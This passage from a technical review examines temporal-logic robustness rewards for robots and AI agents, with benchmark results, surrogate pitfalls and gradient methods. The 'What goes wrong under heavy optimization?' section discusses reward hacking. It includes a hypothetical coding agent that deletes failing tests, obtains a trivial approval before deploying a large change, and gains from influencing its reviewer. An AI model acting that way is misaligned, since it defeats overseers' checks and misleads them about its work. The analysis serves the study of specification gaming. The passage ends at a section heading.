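The weak results all came from tasks that involve contact. In drone ping-pong, the ball has to leave the drone fast enough within 0.08 seconds of the strike and stay in play until it enters the target, and STL-SVPG succeeded in 11.30% of episodes. The arm's version only requires the ball to enter the target within 2.5 seconds, and the success rate was 35.78%. Pillar Pull had the lowest rate, 5.35%. Its rule doesn't specify which two pillars to remove, so there are ten possible pairs, and the drone has to bump the pillars without shaking the plate. A small error in where the drone touches a ball or a pillar can change the outcome abruptly, and simulator derivatives are unreliable near such jumps, although this simulator softens contacts.

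Zheng and colleagues then trained new policies in simulation for a real Crazyflie with a 3D-printed cage. The Crazyflie succeeded in 37 of 60 Random Cue flights (61.67%). With so few flights, the 95% confidence interval is wide, about 49% to 73%, so the result is compatible with the 71.93% from the simulated benchmark.

Ping-pong was much harder. For the real version, the ball had to enter the target from above, and the simulated success rate dropped to 0.78%.

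| Drone ping-pong | Simulation | Hardware, 60 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Drone touches the ball | 25% | 33.33% |
| Valid strike | 3.91% | 6.67% |
| Success | 0.78% | 1.67% |

The hardware rates are slightly higher than the simulated ones, but 1.67% corresponds to a single flight. In another flight, the ball reached the target but the drone then crashed. The simulation seems to have predicted the real behavior fairly well, including how rarely the whole sequence succeeds.

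### Planning with the same technique

STL-SVPIO, the planner from the same group, allows a more direct comparison between a population of plans and plain gradient descent, because both methods use the same robustness gradients. In the simplest test, a point mass must avoid a round obstacle and reach a square goal. Plain gradient descent took 200 iterations and 927 milliseconds and ended with a robustness of −0.068, just short of the goal. With ten plans, Zheng and colleagues reached a robustness of 0.108 in 20 iterations and 19 milliseconds. A mixed-integer solver found a much better plan than either, with a robustness of 0.495, in 325 milliseconds.

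The solver's advantage disappeared on four harder tasks. Within a ten-hour limit, it solved one in which an agent has to wait for another to reach a button, and one in which several agents have to reach their goals at about the same time. When the agents had to pass through a narrow corridor one by one, it returned plans that satisfied its linear approximation of the distances but broke the actual rule. It ran out of time on the 600-step route through a cluttered field. Plain gradient descent failed on both the corridor and the long route. Only STL-SVPIO succeeded on all four tasks. The researchers tuned every method over 100 to 400 settings, then ran the tasks with 100 random seeds.

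However, such plans can be slow to compute. STL-SVPIO took more than ten minutes to plan for a simulated seven-joint arm that had to touch two goals, and the final robustness was 0.029. A robot could not replan at that speed while moving, which is a good reason to train a policy instead.

### Controllers with built-in constraints

A policy trained to maximize robustness can still break the rule from a new starting point. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, try to prevent this with *control barrier functions*, which translate a limit on the robot's position into a limit on its next action. The limit on the action tightens as the robot approaches the boundary. For "eventually reach the region", the boundary initially encloses the robot and shrinks to the target region by the deadline. At every step, the last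 layer of the network solves a small optimization problem to find an action that respects all the limits. This layer is differentiable, so the robustness gradient can pass through it during training.

In the main test, a simulated robot moving in two dimensions had to reach one region within 2 seconds and another between 2 and 5 seconds, while avoiding two obstacles. The horizon was 50 steps of 0.1 seconds each. Over ten random starting points, an older version of the controller with fixed barrier settings reached a robustness of about 0.45. Letting the settings vary over time raised this to 0.6. The full method, which also rewarded the network for keeping the optimization problem solvable, reached 0.7. An ordinary network trained on the same objective scored lower than the full method at nearly every point in training, and several of its paths crossed an obstacle.

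The theory guarantees that the controller follows the rule, but only in continuous time and as long as the small optimization problem has a solution. In practice the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. Several paths with fixed settings crossed an obstacle, while all the paths with time-varying settings followed the rule. Liu and colleagues have no way to convert "until", "or" or nested temporal operators into barriers, so the method cannot handle task rules that use them, such as Unlock.

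### Robot foundation models

A *vision-language-action model* is a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot actions. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave such a model, π0.5, an STL formula as an additional input. A separate encoder turns the formula, represented as a graph of its operators, into tokens. A simulated quadcopter in a warehouse then has to visit certain areas in order, as instructed, while satisfying the formula. The formulas combine limits on the quadcopter's three coordinates with "always" and "eventually", and none contains "until".

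Wang and colleagues trained the model in two stages. It first imitated runs that had kept the given rule. Then it learned from pairs of similar runs, one that kept the rule and one that broke it, to make the good run more likely relative to the bad one. They compared this with a model that imitated the same good runs and also maximized the smoothed robustness directly. For rules that had occurred in training, the results were:

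| Training | Kept the rule | Completed the task | Mean robustness | Lowest robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule as input | 41.3% | 90.5% | −0.35 | −9.11 |
| Imitation | 61.7% | 87.2% | 0.49 | −5.09 |
| Imitation and robustness | 76.2% | 68.5% | 1.62 | −5.72 |
| The same, robustness weight doubled | 78.8% | 45.0% | 2.33 | −5.79 |
| Logic-VLA | 82.0% | 89.0% | 0.81 | −1.62 |

Doubling the weight on robustness raised the drone's rule compliance by only 2.6 points and lowered its task success by 23.5 points. The model with the highest mean robustness did not keep the rule most often, because a run with a very large margin can offset a violation in the average. The robustness loss had no upper limit, so it kept rewarding the drone for moving farther from a boundary it had already cleared. Meng and Fan avoided this in their own work by ignoring any robustness above 0.5. A similar cap might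 reduce the damage here, though it is unclear by how much. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to robustness, since only Logic-VLA learned from runs that broke the rule.

Logic-VLA satisfied 74.8% of rules with new thresholds or time windows and 82.0% of rules with a new structure. The model without the rule as input satisfied 50.0% and 56.8%, respectively, so the drone often satisfies such rules by accident. With otherwise identical training, writing the formula into the instruction as text worked less well than supplying it as a graph. The text version satisfied 66.5% of familiar rules and 70.1% of rules with new thresholds or time windows.

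*Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) does test "until" rules. Its model, TL-VLA, receives a temporal formula instead of an instruction and learns purely by imitation, without any robustness gradient. The researchers tested it on 128 new formulas for a simulated arm, some of which forbid one region until the arm has visited another. The model satisfied the formula on its first attempt in 18.75% of cases, and in at least one of 256 attempts in 59.64%. The same kind of model given ordinary instructions scored 4.17% and 36.98%. The 256-attempt results depend on an exact checker sorting through the attempts afterward, which isn't possible for a robot that acts only once.

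On these arm tasks, formulas helped even without special pretraining. A version that started from an off-the-shelf vision-language model and received formulas scored 14.84% on the first attempt and 48.44% with 256 attempts. On a benchmark of five manipulation tasks in a row, however, the off-the-shelf version completed all five in 48.6% of trials with ordinary instructions but 30.8% with formulas. After pretraining on robot data labeled with formulas, the rate with formulas rose to 62.3%.

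### How far the evidence reaches

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. Of the seven recent systems, only STL-SVPG has flown on real hardware, in 120 flights. The rules are also small, with four basic conditions in Unlock and four or five in the BarrierNet tasks. Horizons range from 50 steps for the simplest BarrierNet task to about 1,000 for Unlock.

All of these experiments used exactly known geometry. The simulator gives the distance from the drone to region Q at every step, and this distance changes smoothly as the drone moves. Vision-language-action models act on camera images and don't receive these distances, but the software that scores their runs still reads them from the simulator. *Differentiable SpaTiaL* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) extends the conditions to relations between shapes, such as "the gripper is inside the goal" or "the cup is to the left of the box".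 Its smooth versions of these relations closely match the results of an ordinary geometry program. The paper shows that gradients can move a path out of an obstacle and into a goal, but it reports no success rate or comparison with another method.

Log-sum-exp can produce false passes, but several of these experiments avoid them by scoring with the exact formula. STL-SVPG, STL-SVPIO, Logic-VLA and TL-VLA count a success only if the exact formula holds, and TGPO's stated goal is the probability of satisfying it. Liu and colleagues report the same smoothed score they used to train their BarrierNet controllers. That score is positive only if the rule holds, but its size mixes the smallest margin with an average. Luo and colleagues also rely on smoothed scores. Even exact scoring can't detect a problem that the formula doesn't cover. For example, the drone trained with the doubled robustness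 weight kept its rule in 78.8% of runs but completed its task in fewer than half.

The researchers also wrote the rules themselves or generated them from templates, and even experts can get an "until" rule wrong. The STL-SVPIO paper describes a button task in which agent 1 may enter its goal only after agent 2 has reached the button. The printed formula instead keeps agent 2 out of its own goal until agent 1 has reached the button. This may be just a misprint, but an optimizer would follow the formula as written.

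Luo and colleagues try to learn rules from examples instead. From 30 demonstrations of an arm moving an object past three boxes, their method kept the spatial relations that held in every demonstration and then found the largest margin that all 30 respected. Of the 12 relations it selected, 11 are "eventually" rules, which require a condition to hold only at some moment. An arm could satisfy one of these, "at some moment, the arm is above the second box", and then hit the box.

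## What goes wrong under heavy optimization?

Roboticists proposed temporal-logic rewards partly to address *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) attributes the problem to improvised reward functions that don't capture complex tasks, and uses robustness as the reward instead. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) explains that robustness above zero guarantees that the run satisfied the rule, while a higher hand-designed reward may not reflect better performance.

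That guarantee covers only the exact score of a single recorded run. Training usually smooths the score, averages it over many runs, and records those runs in a simulator at fixed time steps. An optimizer can exploit each of these changes. The resulting faults lie in the mathematics or the simulation, and better mathematics can fix some of them. The written rule can also be at fault, because a run may satisfy it by a wide margin and still be useless or harmful.

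Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which is to train an agent harder and harder on a temporal-logic reward and record when its actual compliance with the rules starts to fall. The evidence comes from smaller experiments, proofs and worked examples.

### Paths that satisfy only the smoothed rule

The clearest demonstration uses the simulated wheeled robot of Damera and colleagues. The robot must stay out of a red disk until it is in a green one during a 2-second window. It must then reach a blue disk and stay there for 2 seconds, and it must avoid an obstacle throughout. The solver searches for the least-effort path that gives every part of the rule a smoothed robustness of at least $c$. It starts from the path that cuts 1.5 centimeters into the red disk and updates it 400 times. The table gives the exact robustness of the resulting paths, in meters.

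| Surrogate | Required score $c = 0$ | Required score $c = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LSE | −0.058 | 0.146 |
| Shifted LSE | 0.045 | 0.218 |
| Generalized mean ($p=0$, $q=1$) | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Generalized mean ($p=-10$, $q=10$) | below 0.001 | 0.141 |
| Sparsemax | 0.087 | 0.248 |

With $c = 0$, the plain log-sum-exp (LSE) path met every constraint but went 5.8 centimeters into the red disk, almost four times as deep as the starting path. LSE overestimates the score when several witnesses tie, and the solver used that error to reduce effort. The solver also returned a violating path even when it started from a safe one that cleared the disk by 30 centimeters.

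The shifted LSE and sparsemax, which never exceed the exact score, kept the robot outside the disk. With $c = 0.2$, they were also the only surrogates that kept it the full 20 centimeters away. Their paths took 1% and 4% more effort, respectively, than the plain LSE path.

An engineer could also keep plain LSE and require a higher score. In this experiment, LSE overestimates the one maximum in the "until" by at most 0.1 meters. For that part of the rule, requiring a plain LSE score of 0.1 is therefore the same as requiring a shifted LSE score of 0.

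Subtracting a constant works for a solver that accepts or rejects paths, but it doesn't help when training maximizes the score of an "until", because it leaves the gradient unchanged. A policy can still raise its LSE score by adding more failed witnesses of about the same value. Zheng and colleagues score the finished policy with the exact formula, but this can't correct the gradients already used to train it.

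### Averages that hide violations

Suppose one policy scores +0.3 in 99 of 100 runs and −5 in the remaining run. Its mean robustness is

$$\frac{99 \times 0.3 - 5}{100} = 0.247.$$

A second policy scores +0.2 every time. Training on mean robustness selects for the first policy, even though only the second never breaks the rule. Each run's score is exact here, so a better surrogate would make no difference.

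Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, point out this weakness in their own robustness-based reward. Bozkurt and colleagues maximize the probability of satisfaction instead for the same reason. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner also prove a lower bound on that probability. A run that breaks the rule adds at most zero to the mean, and a run that keeps it adds at most the highest achievable robustness, $\rho_{\max}$. Without the discounting and extra penalties in their version, this gives

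$$\Pr(\text{rule kept}) \ \ge\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho]}{\rho_{\max}}.$$

If 0.3 is the highest achievable score, the bound guarantees about 82% for the first policy and 67% for the second. The true values are 99% and 100%, so the bound is correct but ranks the policies in the wrong order.

The problem disappears if the environment is deterministic and the agent has finitely many actions. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove that, if almost every starting state also allows a run with a positive score, any policy with the highest expected return keeps the rule with probability 1. Such a policy picks the best run from each starting state, and that run keeps the rule. A neural network with limited capacity may not be able to produce the best run from every start. Training could then favor larger margins on the easy starts over keeping the rule on the difficult ones.

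Some earlier work supports training on robustness. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) argues that in its setting, the policy with the highest robustness also has the highest probability of satisfaction. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues compared the two objectives in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016), using a small grid where an agent's moves went astray 7% of the time. The agent had to visit each of two regions within every two time units. After 2,000 training episodes, the policy trained on robustness met this requirement in 93.6% of test runs, compared with 73.2% for the policy trained on pass or fail. The partial credit that robustness gives for near misses can therefore speed up learning, but the result doesn't show which objective has the better optimum.

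The reward in that test was also an exponential function of robustness, not robustness itself. To split an "always" rule into rewards for single steps, Aksaray and colleagues gave a step with robustness $r$ a reward of $-e^{-50r}$. A step at −0.1 gets about −148 and a step at −0.5 about −72 billion, so steps that satisfy the rule comfortably can't make up for a deep violation. The policy that always scores 0.2 would therefore rank far higher under this reward. For an "eventually" rule, however, the reward is $e^{50r}$, which gives so much weight to rare large margins that the other policy would rank higher.

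Other objectives treat the two policies as follows:

| Objective | +0.3 in 99 runs, −5 in one | Always +0.2 | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean robustness | 0.247 | 0.2 | the first |
| Mean robustness, capped at 0.2 per run | 0.148 | 0.2 | the second |
| Probability of keeping the rule | 99% | 100% | the second |
| Keep the rule with probability at least 95% | allowed | allowed | depends on the other goals |
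| Worst run | −5 | 0.2 | the second |

A cap helps only if it is low enough. The cap of 0.5 in Meng and Fan's neural predictive control would change nothing here. Even with a cap, a single run at −5 counts as much as a hundred runs at −0.05. That weighting may be reasonable for a speed limit, but makes less sense for a rule against unapproved deployments.

A *chance constraint* limits how often violations may happen. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Control for Interacting Agents under Logical Constraints* (2025) requires the robustness to reach a set level with at least a given probability. If that probability is 95%, both policies qualify, and a solver that maximizes the mean still picks the first. Requiring 99.5% would exclude the first policy, but testing this takes many runs. A policy that breaks the rule in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing 100 test runs without a violation.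 To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 consecutive runs without a violation.

The strictest option is to require non-negative robustness on every trajectory the controller can produce. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) calls this *strict satisfaction*. One bad run can disprove it, but no finite number of random runs can prove it. If disturbances have no upper limit, there may be no policy that achieves it. In their work on delays, Wang and colleagues take the worst case over a narrower set. One of their objectives scores each run by its lowest robustness under any time shift up to a set limit, then averages these scores over runs, so a policy with one terrible run can still score higher than its alternatives.

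The minimum can also hide violations within a single run. Once the robot arm has gone 10 centimeters into the person's zone, the score of an "always stay out" rule can't rise again, and later incursions of up to 10 centimeters don't lower it further. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a penalty at every step, proportional to how far the agent is violating a safety condition at that moment. This gives the agent an incentive to leave the zone even after breaking the rule.

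### Units that decide what gets fixed

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call it the *scale problem* when a minimum or maximum compares margins in different units. In one of their examples, a car must go faster than 20 km/h whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. At each moment, the robustness is

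$$\max\{4000 - \mathsf{rpm},\ \mathsf{speed} - 20\}.$$

Suppose the engine is at 4,500 rpm and the car at 15 km/h. The margins are −500 and −5, so the maximum is −5 and the gradient points toward a faster car. Measuring engine speed in thousands of rpm changes the margins to −0.5 and −5, so the maximum becomes −0.5 and the gradient points toward a slower engine. Either change can satisfy the rule, but the unit determines which one the policy learns.

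Units also affect the smoothing. Converting every margin from meters to centimeters has the same effect as making LSE 100 times sharper. Varnai and Dimarogonas list a property that prevents this, *scale invariance*, meaning that multiplying all the margins by a factor multiplies the result by the same factor. Scale invariance doesn't help with the car, where only one of the two units changes.

The usual remedy is to divide each margin by a reference value. In the rule for their simulated arm, Damera and colleagues divide each margin by its threshold, which is 10 centimeters for the distance from the person and 5 centimeters for the distance to the pick target. For the car, this method gives −0.125 and −0.25, whatever the units. But the thresholds then act as weights. For the arm, one centimeter counts twice as much at the pick target as near the person, which the designer may not have intended.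 *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) instead rescales each formula's robustness to lie between 0 and 1, using the range of values it can take.

*ROVER* (2025), a method for testing robot policies, avoids the comparison by interpreting robustness separately for each rule, since the scores of different formulas are not calibrated against each other. A solver can also avoid it by treating each part of an "and" as a separate constraint, as Damera and colleagues do at the top level of their rules. This doesn't work inside an "or" or an "until", where the parts are alternatives or depend on each other.

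Zhang and colleagues do handle "or", but their algorithm searches for inputs that make a finished system break its rule, and it doesn't produce a gradient for training a policy. It works on one condition at a time and measures progress as the fraction by which it has lowered that condition's robustness. When they multiplied one of the system's outputs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, the results hardly changed.

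### Rules kept by doing nothing

An agent can satisfy a rule and still do nothing useful. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares robot policies on the rule that the end of the arm must be at a height of at least 0.25 whenever it is in contact. The policy most prone to making no contact scored about 80 in most runs. A score that large can hardly come from the height margin, so it presumably comes from the contact condition, which has a different scale. Training on the mean of these scores would strongly reward the arm for touching nothing.

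Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, offers a way to measure this. In a small grid world, an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and if it ever steps on a square called "act", it must later visit "reset":

$$\mathbf{F}\,\mathsf{goal}\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathsf{hole}\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}(\mathsf{act} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\mathsf{reset}).$$

Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through "act" and then "reset", and the other avoids "act". Both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward. To tell them apart, Bacchiani asks whether a run would still satisfy the formula if "reset" were impossible. The second route would, so the reset requirement played no part in its success. A policy's *vacuity score* is the share of its successful runs that would still satisfy the formula if "reset" were impossible.

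The same test works for the weak until in "never do X until Y". If Y is impossible, the rule reduces to "never do X", which a rule-keeping run satisfies only if X never happened. The vacuity score is therefore the share of rule-keeping runs without X. If a coding agent keeps the approval rule in 90 runs and deploys in 60 of them, its score is one third.

The environment can also cause a high vacuity score. If the reviewer never approves anything, every run that follows the rule is vacuous. Bacchiani therefore computes the lowest vacuity score that any sufficiently rule-abiding policy could achieve in that environment. Only the excess over this minimum reflects what the agent has learned.

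Bacchiani proves that removing a clause, retraining the agent and checking whether its behavior changes can be misleading. If the reward depends only on whether the rule is satisfied, a policy that is certain to satisfy the full rule is also optimal for the weaker rule without the clause. When such a policy exists, the two training runs can end in the same policy, or in different ones by chance.

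One remedy for vacuity is to require some activity. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner removed an operator that accepts "up to $n$ repetitions" from their rule language because an agent can satisfy it trivially, and replaced it with one that requires a fixed number. Such a requirement would be dangerous for the approval rule because the reviewer may have good reasons to refuse. A task reward encourages activity without requiring it, but it can give the agent an incentive to break the rule. If a deployment earns 1 point and a violation loses 1, an unapproved deployment scores the same as doing nothing. The penalty has to exceed whatever the agent could gain from a violation, or the rule has to be a constraint that no reward can offset.

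### Y as a formality

An agent trying to do X can bring about Y in the easiest way that lifts the ban. Suppose a coding agent may not deploy until the tests pass. It could delete the failing tests so that the remaining ones pass. If the rule instead requires a reviewer's approval, the agent could get a trivial change approved and then deploy a large one. Both runs satisfy their rules as written, so exact robustness and a perfect optimizer would not prevent them. Causing a checker to report Y when Y didn't happen is a separate problem.

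The formula makes the second trick easy because an "until" stops applying after its first witness. One approval in the morning permits every deployment for the rest of the day. A better rule brings the ban back after each change to the code:

$$(\neg X\ \mathbf{W}\ Y)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}\big(\mathsf{change} \rightarrow (\neg X\ \mathbf{W}\ Y)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{W}$ is the weak until. Y can also be made more demanding. In the Unlock task of Zheng and colleagues, the drone has to stay in region A for 0.6 seconds, so brushing its edge isn't enough. But a rule about order and duration can't tell whether the reviewer read the code.

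Switching from strong to weak until removes the reward for Y itself, but a reward for deploying restores the agent's incentive to make Y happen, because the rule forbids deploying before Y.

Bacchiani's vacuity test doesn't detect this behavior. If the approval had been impossible, the deployment would have broken the rule, so the approval counts as having mattered. An agent that collects meaningless approvals and deploys every time would get a vacuity score of 0, the best possible.

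### Between the samples and outside the simulator

Even a sound surrogate only guarantees that the agent follows the rule at the sampled moments. The wheeled robot of Damera and colleagues moves at up to 1 meter per second, and the solver checks its position every 0.1 seconds. The robot can travel 10 centimeters between checks, enough to pass through a forbidden strip 5 centimeters wide. An optimizer that minimizes effort may well find such shortcuts, since the score doesn't penalize them.

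A safety margin closes the gap if there is a limit on how fast the predicate margin can change. Let $L$ be this limit and $h$ the time between samples. Every moment is within $h/2$ of a sample, so an "always" condition holds throughout the run if its margin at every sample is at least

$$\frac{Lh}{2}.$$

For the wheeled robot, the required margin is 5 centimeters. The sparsemax path with $c = 0$ stayed 8.7 centimeters from the red disk, which is enough. The shifted LSE path, at 4.5 centimeters, just misses the requirement, although a 10-centimeter step can hardly cut that far into a large round disk. Sampling more often reduces the required margin but adds time steps to the run, which under LSE can dilute the gradient weight on a brief violation. Uzun and colleagues introduced their smooth score in 2024 and left the behavior between samples to future work, which Uzun and Açıkmeşe took up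 in 2026.

Errors in the simulator become more harmful as the search gets more thorough. Suppose 64 policies are equally good and the simulator misjudges the robustness of each by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the policy with the highest score will look about 0.23 better than it is. Zheng and colleagues choose among their 64 policies using separate validation cases, which corrects for lucky starting conditions but not for errors in the physics if those cases run in the same simulator. Gradient training may make such errors even more harmful, because it moves the policy in whatever direction raises the simulated score.

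The drone flights showed no clear sign of this, since the real success rates were close to the simulated ones. Zheng and colleagues still list sufficiently accurate dynamics as a requirement of their method, and they suggest better *domain randomization*, which varies the simulated physics from run to run. This makes it harder for a policy to rely on any one error in the simulation. But if training maximizes the average over the simulated worlds, a policy can again offset a severe failure in one with larger margins in the others.

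## Can rules about words and tool calls be differentiated?

The scores in the earlier sections start from predicate margins, such as a distance or a speed. A rule for a language-model agent usually has no such number. The agent either has called the deployment tool or hasn't, and nothing measures how close it came. The obstacle is this missing number, not the logic. *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (Chevallier and Whyte, 2022) mentions the rule that a robot must not tip a cup until it is above a bowl. This has the same form as "never deploy until a reviewer approves", but the cup's angle and position are real numbers, so smoothed minima and maxima work. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) also builds its rules from comparisons between real numbers.

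Sampling is a further obstacle. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then samples one according to those probabilities. As training adjusts the model's parameters, the probabilities change smoothly, but the sampled token stays the same until it switches to another. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere. The tool call, the tool's output and the result of checking the rule all depend on that token, so no gradient flows from them back to the parameters.

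Two other quantities do change smoothly. One is a *degree of truth* between 0 and 1, computed from the degrees of truth of the individual events, and the other is the probability that the agent keeps the rule. Neither is a robustness margin. A 37% probability of keeping the rule describes many possible runs and doesn't measure how close any one of them came to a violation. For a finished trace in which every event is certain, both quantities are exactly 0 or 1, like the original verdict.

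### Degrees of truth

Rules about events usually use LTLf, the version of linear temporal logic for finite traces. In this logic, strong and weak until follow the same recursion, in which $v_i$ is the value of "not X until Y" from step $i$ onward:

$$v_i = Y_i \ \text{ or } \ (\neg X_i \ \text{ and } \ v_{i+1}).$$

The two differ only in the value after the last step, which is 0 for strong until and 1 for weak until.

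*Fuzzy semantics* keeps this recursion but allows any value from 0 to 1, so "and" and "or" need new definitions. Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026) compared three versions in *Time to Reason*, all of which define "not $a$" as $1 - a$. The last column shows the value each version gives the weak until over 100 steps when X is 0.02 and Y is 0.01 at every step.

| Semantics | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ or $b$ | Weak until, 100 steps |
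|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | $\min(a, b)$ | $\max(a, b)$ | 0.98 |
| Product | $ab$ | $a + b - ab$ | 0.37 |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(a + b - 1,\ 0)$ | $\min(a + b,\ 1)$ | 0.01 |

The Gödel version uses the same minima and maxima as robustness. It returns the weakest "not X" value, 0.98, and would still return 0.98 after a million such steps. The product version multiplies the values together, so their small shortfalls from 1 compound. The Łukasiewicz version subtracts the sum of those shortfalls from 1, which leaves a value close to zero.

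In ordinary LTLf, weak until means the same as "strong until, or always not X". Andreoni and colleagues prove that only the Gödel version preserves all the standard equivalences between temporal operators. With the product version, the recursion gives 0.37 for the 100 steps, but "strong until, or always not X" gives 0.41. The product "or" treats its two inputs as independent events, but here they overlap because both are more likely when X is rare, so the formula counts some runs twice. The recursion avoids this by using each event only once. If the events are independent, its result is the exact probability of keeping the rule. An engineer who uses the product version therefore has to choose carefully between logically equivalent ways of writing the rule.

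However, the version that best preserves the logic was not the best for learning. Andreoni and colleagues illustrate their task with a factory where nobody may package a product until someone has inspected it. A network is given only a sequence of images and whether the whole sequence followed the rule, and must work out what each image shows. The actual tests used handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with one to four rules combined. The table gives the percentage of images that the network classified correctly.

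| Image classes in the rules | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 94.9 |
| 4 | 97.7 | 62.2 | 64.0 |
| 6 | 93.3 | 32.1 | 49.2 |
| 8 | 89.2 | 19.9 | 37.6 |

The difference comes from the gradients. Under Gödel semantics, only one image in the sequence gets a gradient, just as exact robustness depends on a single moment. Under Łukasiewicz semantics, the gradient of an "always" over $n$ steps is nonzero for only $1/n!$ of the possible inputs, or one in 3.6 million for ten steps. Product semantics gives nearly every image a nonzero gradient.

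This experiment trained a network to recognize events, not an agent to choose them. The same mathematics applies to both, but an input probability of 0.02 is the network's estimate of the chance that X happened in the first case and the agent's chance of doing X in the second. The rest of this section is mostly about the agent's policy and assumes the event probabilities are correct.

### A probability for each state of an automaton

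The alternative is to translate the rule into an automaton and compute the probability of each of its states. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) represents the automaton as a set of matrices, one for each event. At every step, it averages these matrices, weighted by the probabilities of the events, and uses the result to update the state probabilities, much as a recurrent network updates its hidden state.

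For "never do X until Y", the states are *waiting*, *released* and *violated*. DeepDFA assumes that exactly one event happens per step, which here is X, Y or something else. If X has probability $x$ and Y has probability $y$, the averaged matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1-x-y & y & x \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the rows are the current state and the columns the next one, in the order given above. The agent starts in *waiting*, so its state probabilities after $n$ steps are the first row of $M^n$:

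$$\Pr(\text{waiting}) = (1-x-y)^n, \qquad \Pr(\text{violated}) = \frac{x}{x+y}\big(1 - (1-x-y)^n\big).$$

The rest is the probability of *released*. With $x = 0.02$, $y = 0.01$ and 100 steps, the probabilities are about 0.05 for waiting, 0.32 for released and 0.63 for violated. A 2% chance of violation per step therefore makes a violation more likely than not over 100 steps. The agent keeps the strong until with a probability of 0.32 and the weak until with a probability of 0.37.

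Unlike the verdict on a single trace, these probabilities have useful derivatives. If $V$ is the probability of a violation,

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x} = \frac{y}{(x+y)^2}\big(1 - (1-x-y)^n\big) + \frac{x}{x+y}\,n\,(1-x-y)^{n-1} \approx 13.9.$$

Lowering the chance of X from 0.02 to 0.019 at every step therefore lowers the probability of a violation by about 1.4 percentage points. The gradient reaches all 100 steps but is smaller at later ones, because the chance of X at a late step matters only if the agent is still waiting by then. The derivative with respect to the chance of X is 0.37 at the first step, 0.11 at step 50 and 0.05 at step 100.

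The derivative with respect to $y$ is about −17.9, so making Y more likely also reduces violations. A network usually computes such probabilities by applying a softmax function to scores, and training pushes Y's score up about two-thirds as strongly as it pushes X's down. Therefore, if the agent can influence the reviewer, even the weak until rewards it for getting approval, as long as it has some chance of deploying.

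*NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024), short for neurosymbolic automata, drops the restriction to one event per step. It computes the probability of each transition from separate probabilities for the events. If X and Y can happen together and that counts as a violation, the waiting agent is released with probability $0.01 \times 0.98$ at each step. After 100 steps the three results barely change, to 0.05, 0.31 and 0.64.

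Both methods assume independence. Manginas and colleagues write the probability of a trace as a product over its steps, and the probability of each step as a product over the events:

$$\Pr(\text{trace}) = \prod_{t} \ \prod_{i\ \text{happens at}\ t} p_{t,i} \ \prod_{i\ \text{does not}} (1 - p_{t,i}).$$

This can be badly wrong if the probabilities are averages over different kinds of runs. Suppose the agent is reckless in 10% of its runs, where it has a 20% chance of doing X at every step, and never does X in the others. The average chance of X is still 0.02 per step, so the automaton computes a violation probability of 0.63. The true figure can't exceed 0.10, because only the reckless runs contain X.

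A language model can avoid this error because it computes each token's probability from all the tokens before it. But those earlier tokens have to be definite, which brings back the problem of sampling.

### Sampling with a gradient

*Gumbel-softmax* sampling replaces a random choice with a blend that is almost a choice. It starts from an exact method for drawing one of several options with probabilities $p_i$. For each option, draw a random number $G_i$ from the Gumbel distribution, add it to $\log p_i$, and pick the option with the largest sum. All the randomness now comes from $G$, which doesn't depend on the model's parameters. Picking the largest sum still causes a jump, so the method replaces this step with a softmax at temperature $\tau$:

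$$\tilde a_i = \frac{e^{(\log p_i + G_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\log p_j + G_j)/\tau}}.$$

Suppose the probabilities are 0.02 for X, 0.01 for Y and 0.97 for anything else, and the random numbers are 4.2, 0.2 and −0.3. Adding each random number to the natural log of its probability gives 0.29, −4.41 and −0.33, so an exact draw would pick X. At $\tau = 1$, the softmax gives a blend of 65% X, 35% "anything else" and almost no Y. At $\tau = 0.1$, the blend is 99.8% X.

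A low temperature therefore comes closer to a real choice, but it makes the gradient less useful. In this example, lowering the temperature to $\tau = 0.1$ reduces the slope of the X share with respect to $\log p_X$ from 0.23 to 0.02, but if the two leading sums were nearly equal, the slope would be about 2.5. At low temperatures, most samples therefore have almost no gradient and a few have a very large one, as with the steep ramps in physics simulators. A high temperature avoids this, but the blend no longer resembles anything the agent could do.

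### Adding the rule to a sequence model's loss

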